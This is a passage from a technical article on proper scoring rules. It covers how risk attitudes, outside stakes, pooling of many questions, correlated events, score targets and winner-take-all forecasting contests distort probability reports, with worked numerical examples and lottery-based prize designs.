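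Kothiyal and colleagues suggest a different remedy, in two steps. First, they add a bonus of one point whenever the event occurs. The rule remains proper, and the forecaster now always scores at least as much when the event occurs as when it doesn't. The forecaster therefore uses a single set of weights and reports w(p) for beliefs on both sides of 1/2. Second, following Offerman and colleagues, they ask the same person about events with known probabilities, such as coin flips. If someone gives the same report for rain tomorrow as for an event with a known probability of 0.8, the payer infers that the person's belief in rain is 0.8.

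This takes many extra questions, and it works only if different beliefs have different decision weights. Under conditional value at risk with α = 0.5, every belief below 1/2 has a decision weight of zero. With the bonus in place, the forecaster reports all of them as zero.

### When the forecaster already has a stake in the event

A forecaster with perfectly smooth utility can also misreport at tiny stakes if the event matters to it for other reasons. Suppose it has wealth W and will receive a further X dollars if the event occurs, whatever it reports. A shareholder who forecasts whether the share price will rise is in this position. Its final wealth is W + X + kS₁ if the event occurs and W + kS₀ if not. Putting these totals into the odds formula and letting k approach zero gives

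r/(1 − r) → p/(1 − p) × U'(W + X)/U'(W).

The payment for the forecast has disappeared, but X remains. Kadane and colleagues analyzed this effect in their 1988 paper on outside stakes. With exponential utility, the last factor is e^(−aX). If aX is 0.5, the odds for a belief of 0.8 fall from 4 to 2.43, and the report is about 0.71. A lower report pays more if the event does not occur, which is when the shareholder is poorer, so the score acts as a small amount of insurance. Someone who would lose from the event has the opposite incentive, and at aX = −0.5 reports the same belief as about 0.87.

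For a forecaster with a risk tolerance of $10,000, aX = 0.5 means an outside stake of $5,000. The distortion is roughly −p(1 − p) · aX when aX is small, so an outside stake of about $600 is enough to move this forecaster's report by 0.01. With that stake, reducing the payment for the forecast cannot bring the distortion below 0.01.

Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, had already made the point against Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability theory. De Finetti's "hypothesis of rigidity" held that a questioner can ignore the curvature of an expert's utility as long as the payoffs are small. Kadane and Winkler add a second condition, that the expert's fortune apart from those payoffs is independent of the event. The fortune may still be uncertain, because uncertainty unrelated to the event changes the average marginal utility equally whether or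 not the event happens, so the ratio stays at 1.

Kadane and colleagues found particularly extreme results for a market at equilibrium, and an example suggests why. Suppose contracts that pay $1 if the event occurs trade at 60 cents, and the forecaster has exponential utility with a = 0.01 per dollar. With a belief of 0.8, it buys about 98 contracts, after which another one is no longer worth the risk. Its outside stake is then $98, which multiplies its odds by 0.375, from 4 to 1.5, so it reports 0.6. With a belief of 0.9, it buys about 179 contracts and also reports 0.6. In both cases, the forecaster has already traded until no small bet at the market price appeals to it. A scoring rule with a tiny stake is another small bet, so the payer learns only the market price, which is already public.

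Paying in lottery tickets does not remove this distortion either, because a risk-averse forecaster values the prize less when the event has already made them richer.

### Rabin's theorem

Cutting the stake further makes sense if distorted reports at a stake of a few dollars come from ordinary curved utility. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Rabin, 2000) gives a reason to doubt that they do. Its theorem concerns people who maximize the expected utility of their total wealth and have a concave utility function. If such people turn down small favourable gambles over a wide range of wealth levels, they must also turn down large gambles that almost anybody would take.

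A simple version of the argument needs only a few lines. Suppose a person turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at every level of wealth w. Then

U(w + 11) − U(w) ≤ U(w) − U(w − 10).

Because U is concave, the left side is at least 11 · U'(w + 11), and the right side is at most 10 · U'(w − 10). Marginal utility must therefore fall to at most 10/11 of its previous value with every $21 of extra wealth. These small drops compound, so after a gain of $2,100, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth at the start.

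No prize, however large, can be worth more to this person than 21 · U'(w) · (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231 · U'(w), or 231 times the value of one dollar now. Marginal utility rises by a factor of at least 11/10 for every $21 of wealth lost, so a loss of $168 lowers utility by at least 240 · U'(w). The person must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $168 or gaining any sum, however large.

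The same calculation is easier for a forecaster with exponential utility, who refuses every 50-50 gamble that could lose more than (ln 2)/a, however large the gain. The table applies this to a forecaster with a belief of 0.8 who answers one question for a $1 stake.

| Report for p = 0.8 at a stake of $1 | Implied a, per dollar | Refuses an even gamble with any gain if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
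| 0.799 | 0.01 | $69 |
| 0.791 | 0.1 | $6.93 |
| 0.720 | 1 | $0.69 |

Few people who report 0.72 would refuse a fifty-fifty bet to win a million dollars or lose one dollar. The subject with a risk tolerance of $20 in the discussion of Bickel's limits is similarly implausible, since that person would refuse to risk $14 on a fifty-fifty bet for any prize. At a stake of $1, a forecaster with a more believable risk tolerance of $10,000 would report a probability that differed from its belief by only about 0.00001.

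Under expected utility over wealth, small stakes shrink the distortion from curvature so much that experimenters should hardly ever see it. Kothiyal and colleagues cite Rabin, among others, in support of treating utility as linear at the moderate stakes usual for scoring rules. If people who are paid a few dollars still move their reports noticeably towards 1/2, they probably have one of the other attitudes described above or are making mistakes. Rabin considered loss aversion the more direct explanation of people's caution over small gambles.

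### Replies to Rabin

The theorem assumes that a person would refuse the small gamble over a range of wealth levels. Someone who refuses to risk $10 to win $11 only when their wealth is exactly $50,000 could have a kink in their utility function there and behave normally at other wealth levels. This exception is a weak defense of expected utility in practice, since most people who refuse the gamble today would presumably also refuse it after finding $100.

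Cox and Sadiraj published a more far-reaching reply in 2006. According to Schechter's summary in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006), they argue that the problem Rabin found affects the expected utility of wealth but not the expected utility of income. A person who applies a utility function to each gain or loss separately may be cautious about the first few dollars and bolder about larger amounts. Refusing a $10 gamble at many levels of wealth then shows only the shape of the function near zero income, so the refusals do not compound into extreme caution about large gambles.

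The drawback of this reply is that a person who starts again from zero with every payment is already using a reference point. But smooth curvature could still explain small-stakes caution, so a smaller stake might help. The payer would then have to set the stake by the person's risk tolerance for small payments, which might be $20, rather than their risk tolerance for wealth. If utility of income has the square-root form, however, no stake is small enough to remove the distortion.

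Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to general theories that abandon expected utility. So replacing probabilities with decision weights, while still evaluating total wealth, may not be enough to explain caution over a few dollars. Models in which people judge the payment by itself, against some reference point, seem better able to explain it.

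Offering the same person two different stakes gives some evidence about which model applies. A forecaster with a belief of 0.8 and a smooth utility function with a = 0.05 per dollar should report about 0.756 at a $10 stake and 0.795 at $1. A forecaster with the same belief who weights losses twice as heavily as gains, and whose reference point moves with the stake, should report 0.667 at both stakes.

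## Summing or averaging scores over many questions

A payer who asks many questions can keep the stake on each one unchanged and rely on good and bad luck averaging out. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of 100 independent events has probability 0.8 and reports honestly. Each quadratic score then has a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The total has a mean of 84 and a standard deviation of 2.4, or about 3% of the mean. With 10,000 questions, the standard deviation is only 0.3% of the mean. The pooling argument is that a forecaster who cares about the total has almost no risk left to avoid, so it should report what it believes. Whether this is right depends on what the utility function applies to and on the kind of risk aversion.

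### Three objectives for the same questions

Write s₁, …, s_N for the scores on N questions and T for their total. The forecaster could be maximizing any of these:

- utility of each score, then summed: E[U(ks₁)] + … + E[U(ks_N)]
- utility of the sum: E[U(kT)]
- utility of the average: E[U(kT/N)]

Under the first objective, the other questions don't affect any report. With exponential utility and a scaled risk aversion of c = 1, the forecaster reports a belief of 0.8 as 0.720, however many questions there are.

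Experimenters often pay for one question drawn at random. Each question then has a 1/N chance of counting, and the forecaster's expected utility is the first objective divided by N, so each report is again as distorted as it would be for a single question at the full stake k.

Paying for one randomly chosen question costs the payer the same on average as paying k times the average score. The penalty for error is also the same, since a wrong report on one question lowers expected pay by k(r − p)²/N either way. But with 100 questions and c = 1, the forecaster reports 0.720 under the random draw and 0.799 under the average. The reports differ because the draw makes pay depend on the outcome of a single question, a risk that averaging reduces. The advantage of the random draw is that the best report on one question does not depend on the others, even if the events are related.

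That separation relies on expected utility. A forecaster who considers only the worst 50% of outcomes by probability (conditional value at risk with α = 0.5) reports a belief of 0.8 as 0.6 when there is only one question. If we add a second question whose answer the forecaster knows for certain, and pay for one of the two at random, the forecaster reports 0.8. The known question gives the maximum score half the time, so the worst 50% consists entirely of outcomes on the uncertain question, and the forecaster maximizes the expected score on that question.

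### Why a sum can leave the distortion unchanged

Under exponential utility, the utility of a sum is a product. Because the scores are independent, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

**E[−e^(−akT)] = −E[e^(−aks₁)] × E[e^(−aks₂)] × … × E[e^(−aks_N)].**

Each factor is positive and depends on only one report, so the forecaster does best by minimizing each factor separately, as it would if that question were the only one. At c = 1, it reports a belief of 0.8 as 0.720 whether N is 1 or 1,000,000.

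The risk in the total grows with the number of questions, even as it shrinks relative to the mean, and the pooling argument leaves out this growth. Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, considers n independent, normally distributed gambles, each with mean μ and variance σ². Under exponential utility with risk aversion coefficient a, the sequence is worth n(μ − aσ²/2) to the gambler. Both the expected gain and the deduction for risk are proportional to n, so their ratio is the same for any number of gambles.

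*Robust Optimal Risk Sharing and Risk Premia in Expanding Pools* (Knispel, Laeven and Svindland, 2016) draws the same contrast for a growing portfolio. With exponential utility, the certainty equivalent per position stays constant if one agent holds the whole portfolio. If n agents split it equally, each holds the average position, whose certainty equivalent approaches the expected value as n grows.

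### Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers

The economist Paul Samuelson made this distinction in 1963 in *Risk and Uncertainty*, where he recalls offering colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Together, those 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. Samuelson still considered the answer a fallacy for anyone who, like his colleague, claims to maximize expected utility.

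His theorem covers a person who would refuse the single bet at every wealth level the sequence might lead to. Such a person would want to skip the last bet, whatever their wealth by then. The next-to-last bet then effectively becomes the last, so they would want to skip that too, and so on back to the first.

Exponential utility meets the theorem's condition because wealth does not affect whether a person with that utility accepts a gamble. Anyone with exponential utility and a risk-aversion coefficient a above about 0.0048 per dollar refuses a single Samuelson bet, and therefore refuses any number of them.

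Reporting honestly also means taking a favourable bet. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.8, raising the report from 0.72 to 0.8 gains 0.038 points if the event occurs and loses 0.122 if it does not, for an expected gain of 0.0064 points. A forecaster with exponential utility and c = 1 turns down this bet on a single question, and makes the same choice on each of a million questions.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked to subdivide the risk, by taking 100 bets that each won $2 or lost $1, instead of adding to it. He made the same point about insurance. A company that insures twice as many ships also doubles its largest possible loss, and each of the company's owners is safer only if the number of owners doubles too. Summing scores is like insuring more ships with the same owners, while averaging them is like also adding owners in proportion.

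### When repeated gambles become acceptable

Few utility functions meet Samuelson's condition for every gamble. According to Hammarlid, Stephen Ross showed that only linear and exponential utility functions treat the same gambles as unacceptable at all wealth levels. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long sequence might be worth accepting if single bets became acceptable at higher incomes and losses were not infinitely painful at lower ones. In *Adding Risks*, Ross (1999) argued that accepting a sequence of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual".

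Hammarlid gives a sufficient condition for a person to accept a long enough sequence of a gamble. The condition is that the person still values further gains and that, as losses mount, their utility falls no faster than that of someone with exponential utility who would accept the gamble once. The probability of losing money overall shrinks exponentially as the sequence gets longer, and the condition ensures that the pain of large losses doesn't grow fast enough to offset this. For Samuelson's bet, the exponential utility used for comparison must have a risk-aversion coefficient below 0.0048 per dollar.

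Pratt and Zeckhauser called a utility function proper if it behaves in the opposite way, so that independent risks that are undesirable one at a time are always undesirable together. *Standard Risk Aversion* (1993) shows that a utility function is proper if absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence, −U'''/U'', both fall as wealth rises. Power utility, which has constant relative risk aversion, satisfies both conditions.

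*Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) calculates that a person with a relative risk aversion of 2 needs wealth of $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once, $435 to accept it twice and $1,103 to accept it eleven times. These figures use exact probabilities and exclude bets that could bankrupt the person. The paper's general proof is less convincing because it relies on a second-order approximation, which implies that anyone indifferent to one bet should refuse two. Exponential utility is a counterexample, since the factorization shows that a person with this utility who is indifferent to one bet is indifferent to any number of them.

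The results of Ross and Whelan are compatible because they concern different utility functions. When relative risk aversion is above 1, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a very unlikely run of losses can still outweigh all other outcomes.

### Totals that make the forecaster richer

A forecaster paid by the quadratic score differs from Samuelson's colleague in that the payments are never negative. Each extra question adds to the forecaster's wealth as well as its risk. To see the effect, let M be the money from all the other questions. The odds formula becomes

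r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × E[U'(M + X₁)]/E[U'(M + X₀)].

With exponential utility, M cancels because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the last fraction by the same factor. With other utility functions, M matters because it moves the forecaster to a different part of the utility curve.

Under constant relative risk aversion γ, absolute risk aversion is γ divided by wealth. If the forecaster has no other wealth and has the same belief p about every event, its total will be close to Nk[1 − p(1 − p)]. Its scaled risk aversion is therefore about γ/(N[1 − p(1 − p)]), and the small-c formula gives

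r − p ≈ −γ · p(1 − p)(2p − 1)/(N[1 − p(1 − p)]).

For a belief of 0.8 and N questions, the report is too low by about 0.114γ/N. A forecaster with square-root utility (γ = 1/2) reports 0.737 for one question, 0.794 for ten and 0.7994 for 100. With γ = 2, the report rises from 0.643 for one question to about 0.798 for 100. Adding questions reduces the error here, but reducing the stake k does not, because k has dropped out of the formula.

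The improvement comes from the growing total, so a payer could remove the improvement by charging an entry fee. Suppose the forecaster has other wealth W and pays a fee of 0.84k per question. If it reports honestly, its expected profit is zero however many questions it answers. Its absolute risk aversion stays near γ/W as long as swings in the total are small compared with W, so adding questions does not reduce the distortion.

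### Averages

Averaging multiplies each score by k/N instead of k, which for a forecaster with exponential utility is the same as replacing c with c/N. At c = 1, the forecaster reports a belief of 0.8 as 0.7905 with ten questions and 0.7990 with 100. For large N, the distortion is about −0.096/N.

For a forecaster with exponential utility, pooling adds nothing to the small-stakes argument. Averaging 100 scores at a stake of $100 gives the same reports as summing them at $1 each, and an error on one question costs the forecaster the same small amount. Being wrong by 0.1 on all 100 costs a dollar, so the forecaster has a reasonable incentive to avoid consistent errors but a very weak one to avoid occasional carelessness.

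### Criteria that depend on the spread of the total

A forecaster whose risk criterion is scale-free makes the same reports under the sum and the average, because the sum is N times the average. Pooling questions can still reduce the distortion in this forecaster's reports, but shrinking the stake cannot.

Suppose the forecaster values a total at its mean minus b standard deviations. It has the same belief p, above 1/2, about each of N independent events and gives the same report r each time. The mean and standard deviation of its total score are

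mean = N[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]

standard deviation = √N · √(p(1 − p)) · (2r − 1).

Subtracting b standard deviations from the mean and setting the slope with respect to r to zero gives −2N(r − p) − 2b√N · √(p(1 − p)) = 0, or

**r = p − b√(p(1 − p))/√N.**

If the formula gives a value below 1/2, the best report is 1/2. For example, when b = 1 and p = 0.8, the square root of p(1 − p) is 0.4. The formula then gives 0.4 for a single question, so the forecaster reports 1/2. The forecaster reports 0.76 for 100 questions and 0.796 for 10,000.

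The gain from honest reporting grows in proportion to N, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √N, so the deduction per question shrinks slowly. For a belief of 0.8 and b = 1, it takes 1,600 questions to bring the report within 0.01 of the belief. Under exponential utility with c = 1, averaging ten questions is enough.

Other criteria behave similarly once N is large enough for the total to be roughly normal. Conditional value at risk is then the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations (0.80 for α = 0.5 and 2.06 for α = 0.05). With 100 questions and a belief of 0.8, the report is about 0.77 for α = 0.5 and 0.72 for α = 0.05.

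*Asymptotic Analysis of Risk Premia Under Linear Risk Sharing* (2021), by the same three authors, generalizes the 2016 paper's result. Under expected utility with a smooth utility function, the risk premium on the average of n independent risks falls in proportion to 1/n. Under criteria that take the worst expected utility over a set of probability distributions, including pessimistic forms of rank-dependent utility, it falls only in proportion to 1/√n. The paper connects these rates to second-order and first-order risk aversion, respectively. The distortion in a forecaster's reports falls at the same rate as the premium, because the forecaster shades each report only until further shading would lose more in expected score than it saves in risk premium.

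These criteria also allow the choice that Samuelson's theorem rules out. Chew and Epstein (1987) point out in *The rationality of accepting compounds of unattractive gambles* that a risk-averse person whose preferences violate expected utility can refuse a gamble at every wealth level and still accept many copies of it. Samuelson's bet has a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $150. Someone who values gambles at their mean minus one standard deviation refuses a set of up to eight bets, is indifferent to nine and accepts ten.

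Pooling questions does not fully remove the effect of a risk attitude that combines exponential utility with distorted probabilities. *Maxitive monetary risk measures* (2022) considers an insurer with this attitude. As the number of independent claims grows, the premium per claim approaches an ordinary exponential premium for a single claim, with a risk aversion that depends on how the insurer treats very small probabilities. A forecaster with this attitude to its total score would similarly keep an exponential-type distortion in its reports, however many questions it answered.

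### Losses over the total

Samuelson's colleague said he would feel the loss more than the gain, which sounds like loss aversion. Whelan considers this the most likely explanation for his refusing one bet but accepting 100. He calculates that with constant relative risk aversion and wealth of $10,001, the colleague would refuse the single bet only if γ were above 48, but would accept 100 bets only if γ were below about 8.5.

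Loss aversion can explain both answers if the colleague judged the 100 bets by their total. Suppose he weighted losses 3.5 times as heavily as gains. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 3.5 × 0.5 × 100 = −$75 to him. Two bets together are worth −$25, and Samuelson reports that his colleague would have refused two as well. Three together are worth about $56. With 100 bets, an overall loss is so unlikely that its extra weight hardly matters.

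Samuelson anticipated a similar explanation. He noted that someone might refuse a small bet because their utility function has a corner at their current wealth, but he called this a quibble, since giving the person a dollar would move them off the corner. This reply does not work against loss aversion if the reference point moves with the person's wealth.

For a forecaster, suppose as before that losses count twice, with a reference point for the total of 0.75 per question. The marginal value of a point is 2 if the total is below the reference point and 1 if it is above. Writing q₁ for the probability that the total falls short if the event in question occurs, and q₀ for the same probability if it does not, the odds formula gives

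r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × (1 + q₁)/(1 + q₀).

With a single question, q₁ is 0 and q₀ is 1, so a belief of 0.8 leads to the earlier report of 0.667. With ten questions, all at this belief, the report is about 0.775. With 100, honest reports leave the total below 75 only about once in 7,000 attempts. One question can hardly affect whether that happens, so q₁ and q₀ are both close to zero and the report is within 0.0001 of 0.8.

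For beliefs nearer 1/2, the expected total is closer to the reference point, so it takes more questions to bring reports close to beliefs. If the forecaster believes that each of 100 events has probability 0.6, honest reports give an expected total of 76, and the total falls below the reference point of 75 about 13% of the time. The forecaster reports about 0.59, which is much closer to its belief than the 0.5 it would report for a single question.

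Pooling reduces the distortion more slowly if the forecaster compares its total score with its own expectation, as in Offerman and Palley's model. The reference point then rises with the expected total, so adding questions never makes a shortfall unlikely. When there are many questions and losses count twice as much as gains, the forecaster in effect values its total at the mean minus about 0.28 standard deviations. The distortion falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of questions. With 100 questions, the forecaster reports a belief of 0.8 as 0.789.

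If the forecaster instead compares each score with its own reference point as it arrives, they maximize a sum of separate valuations, and pooling has no effect. The payer can choose how the payment depends on the scores but cannot be sure that the forecaster thinks about the total.

### How fast the distortion falls

The table assumes that the questions are independent and that the forecaster's probabilities for them are similar and not 0, 1/2 or 1. The sum and average columns apply only if the forecaster judges the combined score. "Constant" means the remedy does not reduce the distortion.

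| Risk criterion | Smaller stake k | Sum of N scores | Average of N scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility | proportional to k | constant | 1/N |
| Constant relative risk aversion, payment alone | constant | 1/N | 1/N |
| Constant relative risk aversion, payment plus other wealth | proportional to k | 1/N once the total is large compared with other wealth | 1/N |
| Mean minus b standard deviations | constant | 1/√N | 1/√N |
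| Conditional value at risk | constant | 1/√N | 1/√N |
| Pessimistic probability weighting, linear utility | constant | 1/√N | 1/√N |
| Losses count twice, reference point is the safe score | constant | exponentially in N | exponentially in N |
| Losses count twice, reference point is own expectation | constant | 1/√N | 1/√N |

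## When pooling fails: correlated outcomes, thresholds and contests

Averaging many scores removes risk only if good and bad luck cancel, and they don't cancel when one recession or one election settles many questions at once. The pooling argument also assumes that every extra point is worth something to the forecaster. A forecaster who wants to pass a target or beat a rival cares about extra points only when their score is near the one needed to succeed.

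### Questions that share their luck

Suppose a payer pays k times the average of N scores to a forecaster with exponential utility. With independent questions, the money from the others cancels out of the odds formula's ratio of average marginal utilities. With correlated questions it does not, because the occurrence of one event also changes what the forecaster can expect to earn on the others. For small a, the logarithm of the average of e^(−a × payoff) is about −a times the average payoff, so

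**logit r ≈ logit p − a × (expected total payoff if the event occurs − expected total payoff if it does not).**

Let the forecaster give every event the same probability p, and let ρ be the difference that one answer makes to each of its other probabilities. If ρ is 0.3, for example, its probability for any other event is 0.3 higher after learning that the first event occurred than after learning that it did not. The question itself adds (k/N)(2r − 1) to the difference in expected payoff, and each of the other N − 1 questions adds ρ times as much. Therefore

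logit r ≈ logit p − c(2r − 1) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

This is the formula for a single question with a smaller c. The scaled risk aversion falls to c/N when the questions are independent, but only towards ρc as N grows when ρ is positive. The table gives the reports for a belief of 0.8 and c = 1.

| Questions averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 10 | 0.791 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
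| 100 | 0.799 | 0.772 | 0.720 |
| 10,000 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.720 |

At ρ = 0.3, pooling any number of questions reduces the distortion no more than pooling about 3.3 independent ones would. Summing the scores is worse than averaging them because it multiplies c by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. With ten copies of the same question, summing raises c from 1 to 10, and the forecaster reports 0.558.

The same limit applies to scale-free criteria. A forecaster that values its total at the mean minus one standard deviation would eventually report 0.8 if the questions were independent, but at ρ = 0.3 it never reports more than about 0.58.

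Pooling relies on the events being independent according to the forecaster's beliefs. Tosses of a coin are physically independent, but if the forecaster is unsure how biased the coin is, each result changes its probability for the next toss. Events can also be dependent for a forecaster that doubts its own method, because one bad miss makes it less confident in its other forecasts.

Pooling still works if the questions fall into many unrelated clusters of a fixed size, because the distortion then shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Reducing the stake also works, because the limit ρc equals ρ × a × k. At ρ = 0.3 and c = 1, cutting the stake to about a third brings the report within 0.01 of the belief.

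### Hedging one question with another

Correlation can distort a report even at a belief of exactly 1/2, where ordinary risk aversion has no effect. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, with the average paid at c = 1. One question is whether there will be a recession, to which it assigns a probability of 1/2. The other 99 are about whether particular firms will survive, and it gives each firm a 0.65 chance of surviving in a recession and 0.95 otherwise, or 0.8 overall.

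The forecaster reports about 0.786 for each firm, so it scores 0.57 points more on each firm question if the firm survives. A recession would lower its expected average score by 99 × 0.3 × 0.57/100, or about 0.17 points. To hedge against this loss, it reports a recession probability of 0.54.

The higher report is poor insurance, because the recession question has only a hundredth of the weight and the report recovers about half a percent of the loss. But a small move away from an honest report barely lowers the expected score, so it is still worthwhile. The scores on the other questions act like the outside stakes that Kadane and Winkler analyzed, except that here the payer created the stakes.

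If the payer instead pays for one question drawn at random, the forecaster reports exactly 1/2 for the recession but only 0.720 for each firm.

### Aiming for a target

Suppose the forecaster wants its total score to reach a target, perhaps to earn a fixed bonus, and gains nothing from points beyond it. It believes that N independent events each have the same probability p, above 1/2, and gives the same report r for each. When N is large, the total is roughly normal, so the chance of reaching the target depends only on z, the number of standard deviations by which the expected total exceeds the target.

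Write μ for the mean of the total and σ for its standard deviation, so that z = (μ − target)/σ. At the best report the slope of z is zero, which requires μ' = zσ'. From the formulas for independent questions, μ' = −2N(r − p) and σ' = 2√N · √(p(1 − p)). Substituting these gives

**r = p − z√(p(1 − p))/√N.**

A forecaster who is ahead of the target (positive z) shades its reports towards 1/2 to protect its lead. One who is behind (negative z) exaggerates, because extreme reports make its total more variable and so improve its chance of catching up. With 100 questions, a forecaster whose belief is 0.8 reports 0.8 + 2 × 0.4/10 = 0.88 when it is two standard deviations behind and 0.72 when it is two ahead.

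A target of 89.44 points puts the forecaster in the first position. To reach it, the forecaster needs at least 90 of the 100 events to occur if it reports honestly, but only 88 if it reports 0.88. The exaggeration raises its chance of reaching the target from about 0.6% to 2.5%.

Savage's picture shows why 0.88 is the best report. If the forecaster gives the same report r every time, its average score depends only on the fraction of events that occur, and the tangent at r gives that average for every fraction. The forecaster succeeds if the fraction is at least as high as the one where the tangent reaches the target average t, so a lower crossing is better. The tangent never rises above the curve, so it cannot reach t at a lower fraction than the curve does, and it reaches t at the same fraction only if r equals that fraction. The best report is therefore the probability at which an honest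 forecaster would expect to score exactly t. For the quadratic score, this is 1/2 + √(t − 3/4), which is 0.88 for t = 0.8944.

The report no longer depends on the exact value of the belief p. With this target, a forecaster with a belief of 0.6 and one with a belief of 0.95 both report 0.88, so a reader learns only that both beliefs are above 1/2.

Whether adding questions reduces the distortion depends on how the target changes with N. If the target stays within a fixed number of standard deviations of the forecaster's expected total, z is bounded and the distortion shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The forecaster two standard deviations behind reports 0.808 with 10,000 questions. If the target is a fixed average, the distance to it grows like N while the standard deviation grows only like √N, so z grows like √N and the distortion persists. With a target average of 0.8, the forecaster reports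 a belief of 0.8 as 0.724 whether there are 100 questions or a million.

With 10,000 questions, though, the forecaster has very little reason to shade its reports. Honest reports give an expected total of 8,400, almost 17 standard deviations above the target of 8,000, so the forecaster is almost certain to pass whether or not it shades. Even a tiny separate reward for accuracy would then be enough to make it report honestly.

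### Winner-take-all contests

In a contest with one prize, a forecaster has to beat the best score among her rivals. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with one event and two forecasters, the first of whom believes its probability is 0.8 and the second 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not occur, which she thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting a probability above 0.9 instead, she would win if the event occurs, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

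Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way when he won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions. As Witkowski and colleagues recount, he modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

A large field makes exaggeration more attractive even if nobody is especially good. If 30 contestants have independent totals with the same normal distribution, the highest total is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. A typical contestant is therefore in roughly the same position as the forecaster who reported 0.88. The comparison is loose because contestants who answer the same questions share much of their luck, so their totals are not independent.

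Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how quickly the incentive fades. Their contestants predict numbers rather than yes/no events and earn points under the scoring rule of the forecasting platform Metaculus. The top three win prizes. One contestant knows the true distribution behind each answer and can either report it or change its mean and standard deviation. The other 30 contestants estimate the distribution with random errors.

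In a five-question tournament, honest reports put the expert in the top three 13.46% of the time, not far above the 9.7% expected by chance. The best distortion of one question raised this to 16.2%, and the best distortion of two raised it to 17.3%. With 5,000 runs per setting, the difference between 16.2% and 17.3% is small enough to be sampling noise. Sempere and Lawsen conclude that the incentive to distort one question is much weaker after roughly ten questions.

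The figure of ten is weakly supported. The captions of the graphs behind it describe five-question tournaments, and the simulated rivals never adapt. The graphs also cover distorting only one question, and Sempere and Lawsen note that distorting several by different amounts might work better. Other simulations in the same paper suggest the opposite. In a contest with ten yes/no questions, the contestants most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who moved their forecast nearest 50% to 0% or 100% at random, ahead of equally skilled honest forecasters. In another contest, with 100 contestants and 30 numerical questions, each forecaster whose means were slightly off reached the top five about 15% of the time, compared with about 10% for a perfect forecaster.

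### Are contestants honest in the long run?

In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) test the common belief that contestants become honest as the number of events grows. They study contests with independent yes/no events, in which the highest total quadratic score wins, and prove one result against the belief and one partly in its favor.

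The negative result concerns a forecaster who knows much more than its rivals. In one example, each event has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and one forecaster knows which. The others know only that the two probabilities are equally likely, so they believe each event has probability 1/2. A forecaster counts as approximately honest here if its reports are within 0.04 of its beliefs, measured as a root-mean-square distance over all events. Monroe and colleagues show that with 32 or more events, if the rivals are approximately honest, the informed forecaster does strictly better by reporting 0.7 and 0.3 than by being approximately honest too. So this contest has no approximately honest equilibrium, however many more events are added.

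The argument about fixed targets explains the result. Rivals who report 1/2 every time score exactly 0.75 per event. If the informed forecaster reports honestly, it beats them only when the more likely outcome happens in at least 23 of 32 events. If it reports 0.7 and 0.3 instead, 20 events are enough.

If rivals report exactly 1/2, hedging cuts the forecaster's chance of losing from about 0.08% to less than 0.001%. The theorem rules out honest equilibria, but it does not show that honesty greatly reduces a forecaster's chance of winning. Monroe and colleagues measure honesty by the distance between report and belief, not by this loss. They also leave open what contestants would do instead, since nobody has found the equilibrium for more than two events even in this example.

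Their positive result covers two forecasters who each think the contest is close, meaning that each is quite unsure of the final difference between their totals and puts its own chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%. One question then has little effect on who wins, so the chance of winning is nearly linear in the score on that question. A forecaster who maximizes a nearly linear function of a proper score reports a probability close to its belief. Monroe and colleagues prove that the largest error on any question shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/4), where m is the number of questions. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many questions. The formula for targets suggests that the actual distortion shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/√m.

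But more events also make the contest less even. If one forecaster is slightly better, its expected lead after m events grows like m while the standard deviation of that lead grows like √m, so eventually both forecasters know who will win. Honest reporting is therefore most likely when there are enough events to make each one unimportant, but not so many that the better forecaster is sure to win.

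Monroe and colleagues expect forecasters to report less honestly when more than two of them are good, because each has to beat the best of the others. They suggest that organizers reveal less on the leaderboard, so that contestants do not know when they are far ahead or behind. They also conjecture that with enough events the best forecaster still usually wins, even if the reports are far from honest, in which case an organizer who only wants to find talent may not mind the distortion.

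### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic winner can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy for every belief. A finite set of yes/no events can produce only finitely many patterns of winners, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some different reports must give the same chance of winning.

Their alternative is a lottery for the prize. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, a forecaster's chance of winning on a single event is

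1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

These chances are never negative and add up to 1. With several events, each forecaster's chance is the average over the events. A forecaster cannot influence the others' scores, so her chance of winning is a constant plus a multiple of her own proper score, and she does best by reporting her belief. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster estimates her chance of winning at 50.5% if both report honestly and 49.4% if she reports 0.95 instead.

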